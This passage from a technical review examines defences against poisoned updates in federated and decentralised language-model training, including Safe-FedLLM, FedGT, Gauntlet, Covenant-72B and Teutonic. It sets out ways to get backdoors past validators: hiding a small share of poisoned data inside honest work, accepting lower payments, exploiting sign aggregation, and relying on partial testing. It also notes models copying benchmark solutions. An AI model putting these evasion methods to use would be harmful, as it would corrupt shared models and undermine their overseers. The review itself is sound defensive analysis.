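| Krum | 55.4% | 27.9% | 4.16 |
| DnC | 56.0% | 25.4% | 4.00 |
| Repair after training | 77.3% | 84.2% | 4.23 |

(DnC removes updates that stand out along the direction in which the updates vary most. The other two defences, FoolsGold and Residual, did no better than plain averaging on either safety measure.)

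According to the paper's abstract, existing defences improve results by at most four percentage points, but its tables include larger improvements. With WildChat and the machine-written attack data, DnC raised the rule-based score from 30.6% to 45.6%, still far below the 79.0% without an attack.

Ye and colleagues explain that honest and malicious clients both train the model to answer in detail, so their updates look alike. The set-up was also unfavourable to Krum. Its formula leaves no neighbours to compare when a round has three updates and one attacker among them, and attackers outnumbered honest clients in about 18% of rounds. But Krum and DnC still failed in tests with 50 and 100 clients.

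Their own defence repairs the finished model instead of filtering updates. The server trains it for 500 further steps on 1,000 examples, which include harmful requests with safe answers. In the version shown in the table, another language model writes these examples. The repaired model scores below the never-attacked model on safety under the rule, but well above it under MD-Judge. A server that selected updates by safety would therefore have to choose a scoring method as well as a set of requests.

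*Safe-FedLLM* repeated the attack with newer models and seven defences that compare or reweight updates. With 30% malicious clients and the same two datasets, between 11% and 21% of responses were safe with these defences, compared with 15% with plain averaging. Of all the methods tested on WildChat, Multi-Krum had the highest helpfulness score and the lowest MD-Judge safety score.

The paper's own defence, a classifier that recognises malicious adapters, raised the share of safe responses on LMSYS-Chat to 66–77%. Ye and colleagues had seen no clusters when they compared whole updates, but a classifier trained on labelled examples can detect a difference that a measure of overall similarity misses. The classifier was trained on the same datasets that the simulated clients used, so it might do worse against an unfamiliar attack. It also requires all clients to initialise their adapters with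 the same random seed used in the classifier's training.

Later work describes more harms that a measure would have to cover. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients train the model to refuse requests about a chosen group, such as lawyers or members of a political party. The model's general safety score can stay high because the test counts refusals as safe. *FedDetox* (2026) deals with clients that unknowingly hold toxic data, and filters the data on their devices before training.

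A poisoned update may also come mostly from ordinary data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when 5% of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers, attacks on the resulting models succeeded 94–96% of the time. For a client with 500 examples, 5% is 25, and the other 475 could improve the update's score on ordinary validation text. However, the models in the paper were trained centrally, and in federated training, averaging with honest clients would dilute the effect.

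### Errors in expert-built benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. OpenAI created it in 2024 by selecting 500 problems from a larger benchmark, after three experts had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark has serious flaws. Some tests required details that were not in the problem description, such as the exact name of a function.

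The audit also found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which they had evidently seen in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review classified 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. An independent audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

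Some of these errors affect selection more than others. If 30% of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks reject every solution, it is as informative as a benchmark of 700 tasks. Other flaws can favour the wrong update. Some SWE-Bench Pro tests passed incomplete fixes, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

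### Combining measures

No single measure covers everything, so an operator may want to combine several. But the measures have different units, and any way of adding them up gives each a weight. Suppose an operator scores updates on general helpfulness, medical questions in Swahili, and safety. Client A has ordinary conversations. Client B has medical conversations in Swahili, and its update makes the model answer some questions about drug doses that the safety test counts as harmful. Client C is malicious. The first three columns of figures show each update's effect on the three measures in standardised units. The other columns show its total under different weights, which are listed in the same order as the measures.

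| Client | Helpfulness | Swahili | Safety | Equal weights | 70/10/20 | 40/0/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | +3 | −1 | 0.67 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| C (malicious) | +3 | 0 | −4 | −0.33 | 1.3 | −1.2 |

If the server keeps the best two updates, it rejects the attacker's under equal weights, but under weights of 70/10/20 it rejects client B's and keeps the attacker's. An operator who cares about safety but has no test in Swahili might use weights of 40/0/60. Client B then gets no credit for its main contribution, and a server that rejects updates with negative scores would drop its update. Weighting therefore tends to disadvantage clients with uncommon languages or specialist tasks, and those whose legitimate work involves sensitive subjects.

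An operator who requires every update to pass every test doesn't have to assign weights to the tests, but still decides how much each one counts by setting its pass mark. This rule also rejects more honest updates. An honest update with a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests has about a 40% chance of failing at least one.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The objection that metrics are unclear is now much weaker for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of varied text. This training aims to lower next-token loss, and open pretraining projects already use that loss to score updates. In *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated*, Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to seven billion parameters across separate clients. They found that differences between the clients' data mattered much less than for the small models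 common in federated learning, so honest updates may also be less likely to score badly. The operator still has to choose how much of each language and subject to include in the validation text, and a low loss does not rule out a backdoor.

Whether a fine-tuned model has a clear measure of performance depends on its purpose. A model that only sorts medical reports into categories has one, just as a digit classifier does. A general assistant still lacks a clear measure, and the available ones can rank the same models in opposite orders.

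A safety test on each update might still catch the attacks described above, though none of these studies used one to select updates. In the *Safe-FedLLM* experiment with 30% malicious clients, the gap in safety was 61 points after 100 rounds, or about 0.6 points per round. Malicious updates made up about 30% of the average, so if their effects added up, each would have lowered safety by about two points when applied alone. On the 520 AdvBench requests, the difference in score between two versions of the model that disagree on 4% of responses has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The test would therefore detect many of these updates, but it would miss some and reject some honest ones.

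## The cost of testing every update

A server that tests 100 updates has to run the model on its validation data 100 times. This takes moments for a small image classifier, but Ren and colleagues doubted that it would be practical for a foundation model.

### Operations per update

When a language model reads a token, it uses each of its parameters (its weights) in about two arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls this the standard count. Testing m updates on D validation tokens with a model of N parameters therefore takes about

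2 × m × D × N

operations. Suppose the model has 7 billion parameters and the server tests 100 updates on 1 million tokens. Each update takes 1.4 × 10^16 operations, and the whole round takes 1.4 × 10^18. Hardware that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly the speed of one high-end data-centre processor, needs 35 seconds per update and 58 minutes per round.

The formula omits part of the work of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counts the omitted part as 2 × layers × context length × layer width operations per token. For a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, that adds about 4% to the formula's total on texts of 2,048 tokens, but 61% on texts of 32,768.

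The number of tokens depends on what the server measures. In an earlier example, it needed 80,000 questions to detect an advantage of 0.1 percentage points in accuracy. At 200 tokens for each question and its answer together, that is 16 million tokens and nearly 16 hours per round. The real time would probably be longer, because a model writes its answers one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently than reading finished text.

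### Testing compared with training

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, counts two for the forward pass, which produces the prediction, and four for the backward pass. Two of those four carry the error signal back through the layers, and the other two compute how to change each weight.

If each client trains on T tokens per round and the server tests each update on D validation tokens, testing takes D/(3T) as many operations as all the clients' training together. The size of the model and the number of clients cancel out, so a larger model does not by itself make testing take a larger share of the computation. With 1 million validation tokens and clients that each train on 10 million tokens, testing adds 3.3% to the training computation. If the clients fine-tune on only 100,000 tokens each, testing takes more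 than three times as much computation as training. The objection that testing takes too much computation is therefore much stronger for short fine-tuning rounds than for pretraining.

But the clients work in parallel, and the server may have to do all the testing itself. On the hardware in the example, a client would finish its 10 million tokens in 17.5 minutes, and the server would then need 58 minutes for the tests. Because the tests are independent, a server with four such processors could finish them in under 15 minutes.

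Some training systems repeat the forward pass to save memory, as *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes. Training then takes about eight operations per parameter per token, which reduces the compute used for testing to 2.5% of that used for training.

### What LoRA saves

LoRA greatly reduces storage and transfer. A full update to the 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB at two bytes per weight, so 100 updates need 1.4 TB. The rank-8 adapters described earlier are about 8 MB each, or 0.8 GB for all 100. The server can keep one copy of the original model and swap the adapters in and out.

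The forward pass takes as much compute as before, because the validation text still has to go through all 7 billion frozen weights. For each client, the server also has to recompute everything after the first layer with an adapter, because the model's internal values differ from client to client from that point on.

LoRA does reduce the computation needed for training. The backward pass still carries the error signal through the frozen weights but no longer calculates changes to them, which leaves about four operations per parameter per token instead of six. Testing therefore takes more computation relative to training, rising from 3.3% without LoRA to 5% with it in the example with 10 million training tokens.

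The server can save more computation if clients train adapters only in the last layers, such as the last 8 of 32. It can then run the validation text through the first 24 layers once, store the results and reuse them for every client. For 100 updates, this cuts the work by about three-quarters. But clients can't change how the earlier layers process text, which may limit what they can teach the model.

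### Why Zeno's tests were cheap

Xie and colleagues considered Zeno's computational load modest. In their experiments, the server evaluated 21 models (the current one and one for each of 20 updates) on four images each, which they count as 84 units of work, where one unit is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Krum compares every pair of updates, which takes 20 × 19/2 = 190 units. The median needed about a quarter of Zeno's computation. Zeno's server also did less work than a single client, since each client computed gradients on 100 images.

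Zeno loses its advantage over Krum at ten validation images, when it needs 210 units. With 100 images, it needs 2,100. Xie and colleagues argue that one example is enough in theory, because the convergence rate in their theorem does not depend on the noise in the validation loss. However, the theorem does not account for the dependence between the chosen updates and the examples used to choose them. A single image still worked in a test where 8 of the 20 clients flipped labels, but a server needs more images to distinguish updates of similar quality.

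For language models, testing an update also takes far more computation than measuring its distance from another update. Computing the distance between two updates takes about three operations per parameter, while running the model on one text of 1,000 tokens takes about 2,000. Evaluating 21 models on four such texts would take 168,000 operations per parameter, about 300 times as many as Krum's 190 distances. Ren and colleagues also object to the amount of computation needed to measure distances between foundation models, but validation needs much more.

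### Testing combinations of updates

Leave-one-out testing of m updates takes m + 1 evaluations, only one more than testing each update alone. The number rises quickly if the server also tries to catch colluding attackers who mask each other, as in the earlier example where two attackers' updates partly cancelled out. Leaving out every pair of 100 updates means evaluating 4,950 more aggregates.

Shapley values go further and account for every possible subset of clients. They come from game theory, where they are used to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. A client's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the clients could join the group. *GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three people working on a project. A or B alone would earn 50 points, and C alone would earn 10. A and B together would earn 60, C with either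 of the others would earn 90, and all three would earn 100.

| Person | Value alone | Loss if this person leaves | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 35 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 35 |
| C | 10 | 40 | 30 |

A and B can largely replace each other, so leave-one-out undervalues both. Scoring each person alone undervalues C, who adds most in combination with someone else. The Shapley value accounts for both effects, but for m clients the server has to evaluate 2^m models, including the current one. The table shows how long the tests would take in the example with 7 billion parameters, at 35 seconds per model.

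| Test | 10 clients | 20 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Leave out one, then every pair | 33 minutes | 2 hours | 49 hours |
| Exact Shapley values | 10 hours | 1.2 years | over 10^24 years |

The server doesn't have to retrain a model for each subset, because it can combine the updates it already has. But evaluation still took about 98.5% of the computing time when Liu and colleagues analysed such a method with ten clients on the MNIST dataset.

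GTG-Shapley estimates each client's Shapley value from a sample of the orders in which clients could join. It rotates the clients through the first few places, since early joiners seem to contribute most, and stops working through an order once little gain remains. If a round changed the model's accuracy very little, it skips the sampling and gives every client a value of zero for that round. When all clients had similar data in equal amounts, GTG-Shapley was 7.4 times as fast as the best existing method, and its estimates were slightly more accurate.

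Liu and colleagues designed the method to reward clients, and its shortcuts are riskier when it is used as a defence. If attackers cancel out the honest clients' progress, accuracy hardly changes, and the server skips the round in which it most needs to tell attackers from honest clients. Estimating the values only once, after training, was two to three times as fast as a comparable version that estimated them every round, but by then a poisoned update has already affected the model.

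### Cheaper tests and what they give up

The simplest way to reduce testing time is to use fewer validation tokens. With 10,000 tokens instead of 1 million, a round of 100 tests takes 35 seconds, but the standard error of each average loss is ten times as large. The server can limit this problem by testing in two stages. If it screens all 100 updates on 100,000 tokens and then tests only the 30 closest to the cutoff on the full million, the round takes about 23 minutes. However, an attacker whose update looks clearly good in the short test would avoid the long one.

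A server can also test only some of the clients each round, as the Gauntlet system for open language-model training does. Testing ten of 100 takes about six minutes, but the server then has to discard the other 90 updates or accept them untested. If it accepts them and picks the ten at random, a client that attacks in every round has about a 10% chance of going untested for 22 rounds, and a client that attacks only once has a 90% chance of going untested in that round. Testing all 100 clients every tenth round takes the same time on average, but attackers who know the schedule can send honest updates in those rounds.

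The first-order score in *Zeno++* saves much more computation. The server computes one validation gradient, which takes 4.2 × 10^16 operations in the example, or 105 seconds. It then takes the inner product of this gradient with each update, which needs only about two operations per parameter, so scoring all 100 updates adds almost nothing. The total is about a thirty-third of the computation needed for 100 forward tests. But the score estimates the effect of a short step, so it may be misleading for a client that has trained for many steps and whose model has moved far from the shared one.

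Reusing the gradient for several rounds reduces the computation further, as does calculating it on fewer examples, but both make the gradient less accurate. In the theorem for Zeno++, doubling the gradient's maximum age quadruples the part of the bound that depends on that age.

### Group testing with FedGT

Group testing is a way of finding a few infected people without testing everyone separately. A laboratory mixes several samples and tests the mixture, and a negative result clears everyone in the group. Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, apply this idea to clients:

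1. The server assigns the clients to overlapping groups, using a pattern from error-correcting codes.
2. Through secure aggregation, the server obtains only the combined model of each group.
3. The server measures each group's model on a small validation set and also summarises the weights of its last layer in a single number. It clusters the groups on these two values.
4. It treats the cluster with the best average validation result as free of attackers and all the others as contaminated.
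5. It works out from the pattern of results which clients are probably malicious and excludes them from further training.

Suppose clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form another. If only the first group looks contaminated, the server can rule out clients 2, 3 and 5. Client 1, client 4 or both must then be malicious, and the server would need to test another group to find out which.

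In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight groups of four, so the server tested eight models instead of 15. With 30 clients, it tested 12 groups of six. It ran the tests only once, in the first round for MNIST and the fifth for the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, the server therefore ran eight tests in 30 rounds, whereas testing every client in every round would have taken 450. An attacker who waits until the sixth round to send poisoned updates would avoid detection.

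The table shows results for attacks that mislabelled horses as deer in CIFAR-10 and melanomas as harmless moles in a set of skin images. The first figure is the percentage of horses or melanomas that the final model misclassified as the attackers intended. The second is the model's accuracy, averaged over classes for the skin images. RFA is a defence based on the geometric median.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 3 attackers | CIFAR-10, 5 attackers | Skin images, 5 attackers |
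|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.6 / 80.1 | 38.4 / 78.1 | 38.7 / 60.3 |
| RFA | 11.1 / 81.0 | 25.2 / 79.7 | 38.5 / 61.7 |
| FedGT, removing an estimated number | 4.3 / 80.8 | 18.6 / 79.5 | 22.7 / 61.4 |
| FedGT, removing all above a threshold | 4.9 / 79.0 | 5.3 / 76.5 | 17.7 / 54.9 |
| Attackers known in advance | 3.6 / 81.1 | 3.7 / 80.5 | 20.0 / 61.0 |

The group tests gave the wrong result 5% of the time on MNIST, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on the skin images. The server used 100 validation examples and measured how well each model recognised the class under attack. A real server would not know which class that was, though Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest it could monitor every class. For attacks on all classes at once, the error rates were between 2% and 5%.

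Xhemrishi and colleagues calculate how often the threshold version of FedGT would misjudge clients if 5% of group tests were wrong, but they don't report what share of the attackers it caught. Their rates work out to almost no misjudged clients out of 15 with one or two attackers, about two with three attackers, and four or five with five. In the CIFAR-10 test with five attackers, most of the misjudged clients were probably honest, since the attack almost disappeared but accuracy fell four points below that of a server given the attackers' identities.

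Group testing works best when attackers are rare. A random group of four contains no attackers 73% of the time if one of 15 clients is malicious, but only 15% of the time if five are. FedGT always treats at least one cluster as clean, so if every group contains an attacker, it clears the groups that look least damaged.

Mixing updates also dilutes the harm. One poisoned update in a group of four has about a quarter of the effect it would have alone. If the server scores answers that the model generates at random, the noise doesn't shrink with the effect, so each test needs about 16 times as many answers to detect the harm. Eight group tests would then require more answers than 15 individual ones. Loss on a fixed text is less affected, because the differences between the models' losses on individual examples shrink as well.

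Honest clients with unusual data can make a whole group look contaminated. The skin images came from several imaging systems, and two of the 15 clients had very different data from the rest. With no attackers, the threshold version reduced accuracy from 63.3% to 60.7% in a single run. The server can raise the threshold to keep more of these clients, but it will then miss more attackers.

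## Loss-based selection in open language-model training: Gauntlet and Covenant-72B

Since 2025, two training runs have produced language models by using a loss test to choose among updates from strangers. Both runs used Bittensor, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together) that pays people in tokens for computing work. Anyone with suitable hardware can register as a client, without approval or identification, and earn tokens for updates that improve the model. Some people will want the tokens without doing the work, and others may want to damage the model, so a validator tests the clients' work, as the server does in the earlier methods.

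The test is part of a system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* and report its first run, which trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The clients' updates are pseudo-gradients. In the first run, a pseudo-gradient was a compressed running total of the client's recent gradients. In the later, larger run, it was the difference between the client's weights before and after several local training steps.

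### One round of Gauntlet

Rounds have a fixed length. Near the end of each one, the clients have a short window in which to upload their updates to cloud storage, where everyone can read them. The round then goes as follows:

1. The validator runs fast checks on many clients. It looks for updates that are missing, early, late or in the wrong format, and for clients whose copy of the model has drifted from its own.
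2. It picks a few clients at random, five per round in the first run, and measures how much each one's update lowers the loss on random training text.
3. For the same clients, it measures the fall in loss on text that it had assigned to each of them for that round.
4. It ranks the five by their results on the random text and adjusts a long-term rating for each.
5. It combines the rating with the results of the other checks into a score for every client. The scores determine the payments.
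6. The 15 clients with the highest scores contribute equally to the aggregate, and the others contribute nothing.

To check for drift, the validator collects two values from every tensor (block of weights) in each client's model. It averages their absolute differences from its own values and divides by the learning rate. Clients that score above 3 fail the check. In the first run, each round moved every weight up or down by exactly the learning rate, so a client that had missed three rounds would score at most 3.

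### The loss score and the rating

For an update Δ and a set of texts D, the loss score is

LossScore(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

where θ is the current model, L is the average next-token loss and β is the length of the trial step. This is Zeno's score without the penalty for size. Lidin and colleagues set β below the learning rate, because one client's update is noisier than an average of many. With longer steps, more of the scores were negative and the ranking of clients was less consistent.

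A client's loss score can change a lot from one round to the next even if the client does nothing differently, so scores from different rounds are hard to compare. The validator also tests only a few clients in each round. Within a round, however, clients that had processed more text usually scored better. Gauntlet therefore uses only the order of the scores, and feeds each round's ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for games with many players. As with chess ratings, a client gains more by beating a highly rated opponent than a low-rated one, and two clients can be compared even if the validator has never tested them in the same round.

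### Checking that clients did the work

Since all updates are public, a client could copy another's update and upload it as its own before the window closes. The copy would lower the loss as much as the original. The assigned text is meant to expose this. After each test, the validator adjusts a running value μ for the client:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore(Δ, assigned text) − LossScore(Δ, random text))

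The sign is +1 if the update helps more on the assigned text and −1 if it helps more on the random text. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly μ changes.

Suppose client A's update lowers the loss by 0.007 on A's assigned text and by 0.004 on random text, so A gets +1. Client B uploads a copy of A's update, but the copy has no special advantage on B's assigned text, which is different. B gets +1 about half the time and −1 the other half, so its μ stays near zero. If γ is 0.9 and A passes ten tests in a row, its μ rises from zero to 0.65. Each failed fast check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut μ by about three-quarters.

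The check probably doesn't catch someone who registers two clients, trains on both sets of assigned text and uploads the same update from both. The update would do better than average on each set, so both clients could pass.

### From score to payment

A client's overall score is μ times its OpenSkill rating. To set payments, the validator subtracts the lowest score from every score, squares the results and divides the tokens in proportion to the squares. A client three points above the lowest gets nine times as much as a client one point above, and the lowest gets nothing. Lidin and colleagues chose the square so that somebody with ten processors would earn more by combining them into one strong client than by registering ten weak ones.

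Gauntlet chooses contributors by their record, which takes much less computation than testing every update but leaves most of the updates it uses untested. With 25 clients, for example, the validator would test five each round, so on average 12 of the 15 updates in the aggregate would be untested. A client with a good record that sent a harmful update would have a four in five chance of avoiding a test that round. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge the risks from a single bad update and from malicious behaviour that never shows up in the scores.

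They limit the damage by scaling every update to the same length before adding them up. They then keep only the sign of each entry in the total and move each weight by the learning rate in that direction. They report that the scaling greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine clients in practice, but give no figures.

The validator also reduces an update to its signs when testing it, which is a drawback because the aggregate depends on the size of the entries. Ignoring compression, suppose a model has a million weights and 14 honest clients each send an update of length 1 with entries of ±0.001. Their entries for any one weight add up to at most 0.014. An attacker can send an update of the same length with entries of size 0.015 on 4,000 weights, each in whatever direction it likes, and small, correct entries on all the others. The attacker alone then decides the direction of those 4,000 weights.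 In the test, its update has the right sign on at least 99.6% of the weights and gets credit for progress that the honest clients would have made anyway.

### The first run: 1.2 billion parameters

The first model, Templar-1B, trained for 20,000 rounds on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. Participants received a basic training program that processed about 400,000 tokens per round, and were free to change it. Lidin and colleagues compare the result with a model of the same size that they trained centrally using AdamW, a standard optimiser, and with published results for DeMo, the run's compression method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text.

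| Model | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| Central training with AdamW | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| DeMo, published results | 100 billion | 48.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |

Templar-1B did about as well as the centrally trained model after the same number of rounds, and its loss fell faster in the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues take the faster fall as a sign that the payments led people to process more text or tune their settings. But they couldn't measure how much text each client used, so it is unclear whether the run learned as much per token. Without a comparison run that accepted every update, it is also unclear how much the selection contributed.

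The only controlled test of the rating was a simulation with three clients. One did the normal amount of work, one processed twice as much text, and one paused for three rounds, then continued from an outdated model. The rating soon separated them, although the loss scores fluctuated between rounds. This is good evidence that Gauntlet can detect weak or out-of-date work, but the simulation included no malicious clients.

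### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the second run, which was 60 times as large. It trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Nearly all of these were web text from DCLM, a public collection. The last 14.2 billion were a selected mixture of instructions, synthetic web text, code, mathematics and ordinary web text.

Each client needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. In each round it took 30 training steps, which lasted 20 minutes, and then compressed its pseudo-gradient. For every 4,096 values it sent only the 64 largest, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. This cut an update from about 290 GB to 2 GB. The client kept what it had not sent and added most of it to the next round's update. Exchanging the updates took an average of 70 seconds.

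Gauntlet again chose the contributors, up to 20 per round. Before averaging their updates, the system scaled them relative to the median length. If four updates have length 1 and a fifth has length 50, the median is 1, so the fifth shrinks to length 1. With 17 updates of equal length, each client supplies about 6% of the total. The scaling does not change an update's direction, and it relies on most updates having a reasonable length.

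The table compares the model with four others. Two of them, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, were trained earlier over the internet by approved participants only, and the other two were trained in data centres. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly with no examples in the prompt. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to.

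| | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10B | 40B | 72B | 65B | 70B |
| Tokens | 1T | 1.2T | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T |
| ARC Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B performed far better than earlier models trained over the internet and about as well as the two trained in data centres. On MMLU, it trailed both of those until training on the final data mixture raised its score from 62.5% to 67.1%, which put it ahead.

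LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so this is not a comparison with the best models of 2026. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls the run an impressive demonstration but far from the frontier, since it used perhaps 160 processors at a time while leading models are trained on tens or hundreds of thousands. 0G Labs (2026) disputes that this was the largest decentralised run, and says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 using technology developed with China Mobile.

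### The rejected updates

On average, 24.4 clients submitted updates in each round and 16.9 contributed to the model. Gauntlet left out about 31% of the updates, some because of the limit of 20 per round and others because they failed a check, scored badly or looked like copies. If every round had had the average number of submissions, the limit would account for 4.4 of the 7.5 updates left out, and the checks and scores for the other 3.1.

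Lidin and colleagues don't break the rejections down by cause, so readers can't tell how many of the rejected updates were dishonest, faulty, or honest but weak. The number of bad updates that got through is also unknown. The reported numbers are compatible with a run that had no serious attackers.

At least 70 client identities contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues consider this a minimum for the number of participants, because an identity can pass from one participant to another. But one person can hold several identities, so the number of participants could be lower.

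### Why the test was easier here

Covenant-72B partly answers the objection that testing updates to foundation models takes too much computation. The validator limited the work by testing only some of the clients each round, on small batches of text. The 2024 survey's other two objections, about clients with different tasks and the lack of a clear measure, hardly applied to this run.

All the clients were training the same model to predict text from the same collection. Lidin and colleagues (2025) assume that each client's text is a random sample of that collection, and therefore expect honest updates to have similar lengths. There was no honest client whose data was rare in the validation set, such as the only one with medical text in Swahili. The validator also had all the training text, so it could test each client on the text that client was supposed to have used. As in DiverseFL, each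 client had its own standard of comparison. A server cannot do this in ordinary federated learning, where the clients' data is private.

Next-token loss was also a natural measure for a pretraining run. The Covenant-72B team did the instruction tuning, on about 14.8 billion tokens, offline after the open run had ended. The run therefore provides no evidence about selecting strangers' updates during instruction tuning, when the model is learning how to respond to people and the available measures conflict.

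The trusted text came from the public web, and neither paper describes a check for poison in it. Clients knew which collection the validator would use, though not necessarily which passages. Knowing the collection helps an attacker less here than it would with a small benchmark, because fitting an update to more than a trillion tokens is much the same as training the model well.

### Attackers who don't mind losing money

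Gauntlet's defence relies partly on payments, which make it unprofitable to copy updates, run outdated software or do as little work as possible. An attacker with a motive other than profit may accept a loss. Suppose an honest client earns 100 tokens a day, while a client that also plants a backdoor scores slightly worse and earns 95. The attacker gives up only five tokens a day, and the other 95 help pay for the processors.

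Such an attacker can still train on its assigned text. Gauntlet requires this but lets clients add any other data they like, because extra data can make an honest client's update better. A Covenant-72B client with the standard settings trained on 5,760 passages per round. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were sufficient in central training. If each filled one passage, they would make up only about 4% of one round's passages, and the client could do its normal work on the other 96%. The attack might still fail, because averaging with 16 or so other updates would dilute the poison and the compression might remove some of it. The attacker could make up for this by repeating the attack over many of the run's roughly 6,200 rounds.

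Neither paper reports a test of resistance to backdoors, such as planting one to see whether Gauntlet would reject it. The benchmarks they use measure only ordinary performance, so the results could not have revealed a backdoor in either model, though there is no sign that either has one.

Such an experiment is possible, at least in fine-tuning. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies a network in which participants exchange adapters with their neighbours, without a central server. After one participant poisoned its own model, its neighbours' models refused prompts containing a secret trigger 48–63% of the time on average, although they had never been trained on a poisoned example. A defence called CHORUS, in which participants inspect adapters before averaging them, reduced the rate to at most 2.2%. CHORUS needs no shared validation data and no knowledge of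 the trigger. The experiments covered two datasets and two model architectures, and it is unclear whether the method would work on heavily compressed updates in pretraining.

### Trust in the validator

Bittensor has several validators. Each has to put up a stake, tokens that it can lose for dishonest or faulty work, and a consensus procedure combines their payment decisions. But in the 2025 version of Gauntlet, for simplicity, only the validator with the highest stake published the list of the top 15 clients and the location of the saved model that newcomers start from. Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could decentralise both.

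However well the loss test works, that validator could therefore ruin the model by filling the list with its own clients or publishing an altered copy of the model. Honest clients would find it hard to resist, because a client that refused to apply the chosen updates would soon drift from the validator's model, fail the fast checks and lose its payments. A large stake gives the validator a financial reason to behave honestly, but this is again a weak safeguard against someone willing to lose money.

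However, the updates are public, so another validator could download them, repeat the tests and notice if the list contained clients with poor scores. It could not prove fraud from a few results, because the ratings depend on which clients and passages each validator happened to draw.

According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor in April 2026 and accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control over it. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said that Steeves had suspended token payments to the company's parts of the network and shut down some of its infrastructure. Steeves responded on social media without addressing these claims. Both men co-wrote the Gauntlet paper. The accusations remain one side's account, and they don't concern how updates are scored. If they are true, though, one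 person can remove the incentives that Gauntlet relies on by stopping the payments.

### Later runs

Covenant-72B was trained on Subnet 3, one of the separate markets that make up Bittensor. TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer* reports that Steeves rebuilt the subnet as Teutonic four days after the company left. The new version no longer combines updates. Participants download the current best model, train it however they like and submit the result, which replaces the current model if its loss is clearly lower.

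dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the published description of the first resulting model, explains the test. The validator runs both models on the same passages, which it selects using a code from the blockchain entry that records the submission. For each passage, it subtracts the challenger's loss from the current model's. It then resamples these differences 10,000 times to estimate how far chance could have affected the average. The challenger wins only if the lower end of this estimate, at a significance level of 0.001, is above 0.0015.

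Between June and August 2026, 203 of 2,163 challengers won. At this significance level, chance alone would produce about two wins on average if no challenger had a real advantage above the threshold. Every accepted change has to pass this test, which is much stricter than Gauntlet's comparison of five clients on small batches.

But a successful backdoor is more dangerous in Teutonic than in Gauntlet. Gauntlet averages a poisoned update with many others, whereas a winning challenger in Teutonic replaces the whole model, and everyone else then trains from it. An attacker would need to add the backdoor while improving the loss on ordinary text by slightly more than the threshold. Later training might weaken the backdoor, but the loss test would not reject the model for having it.

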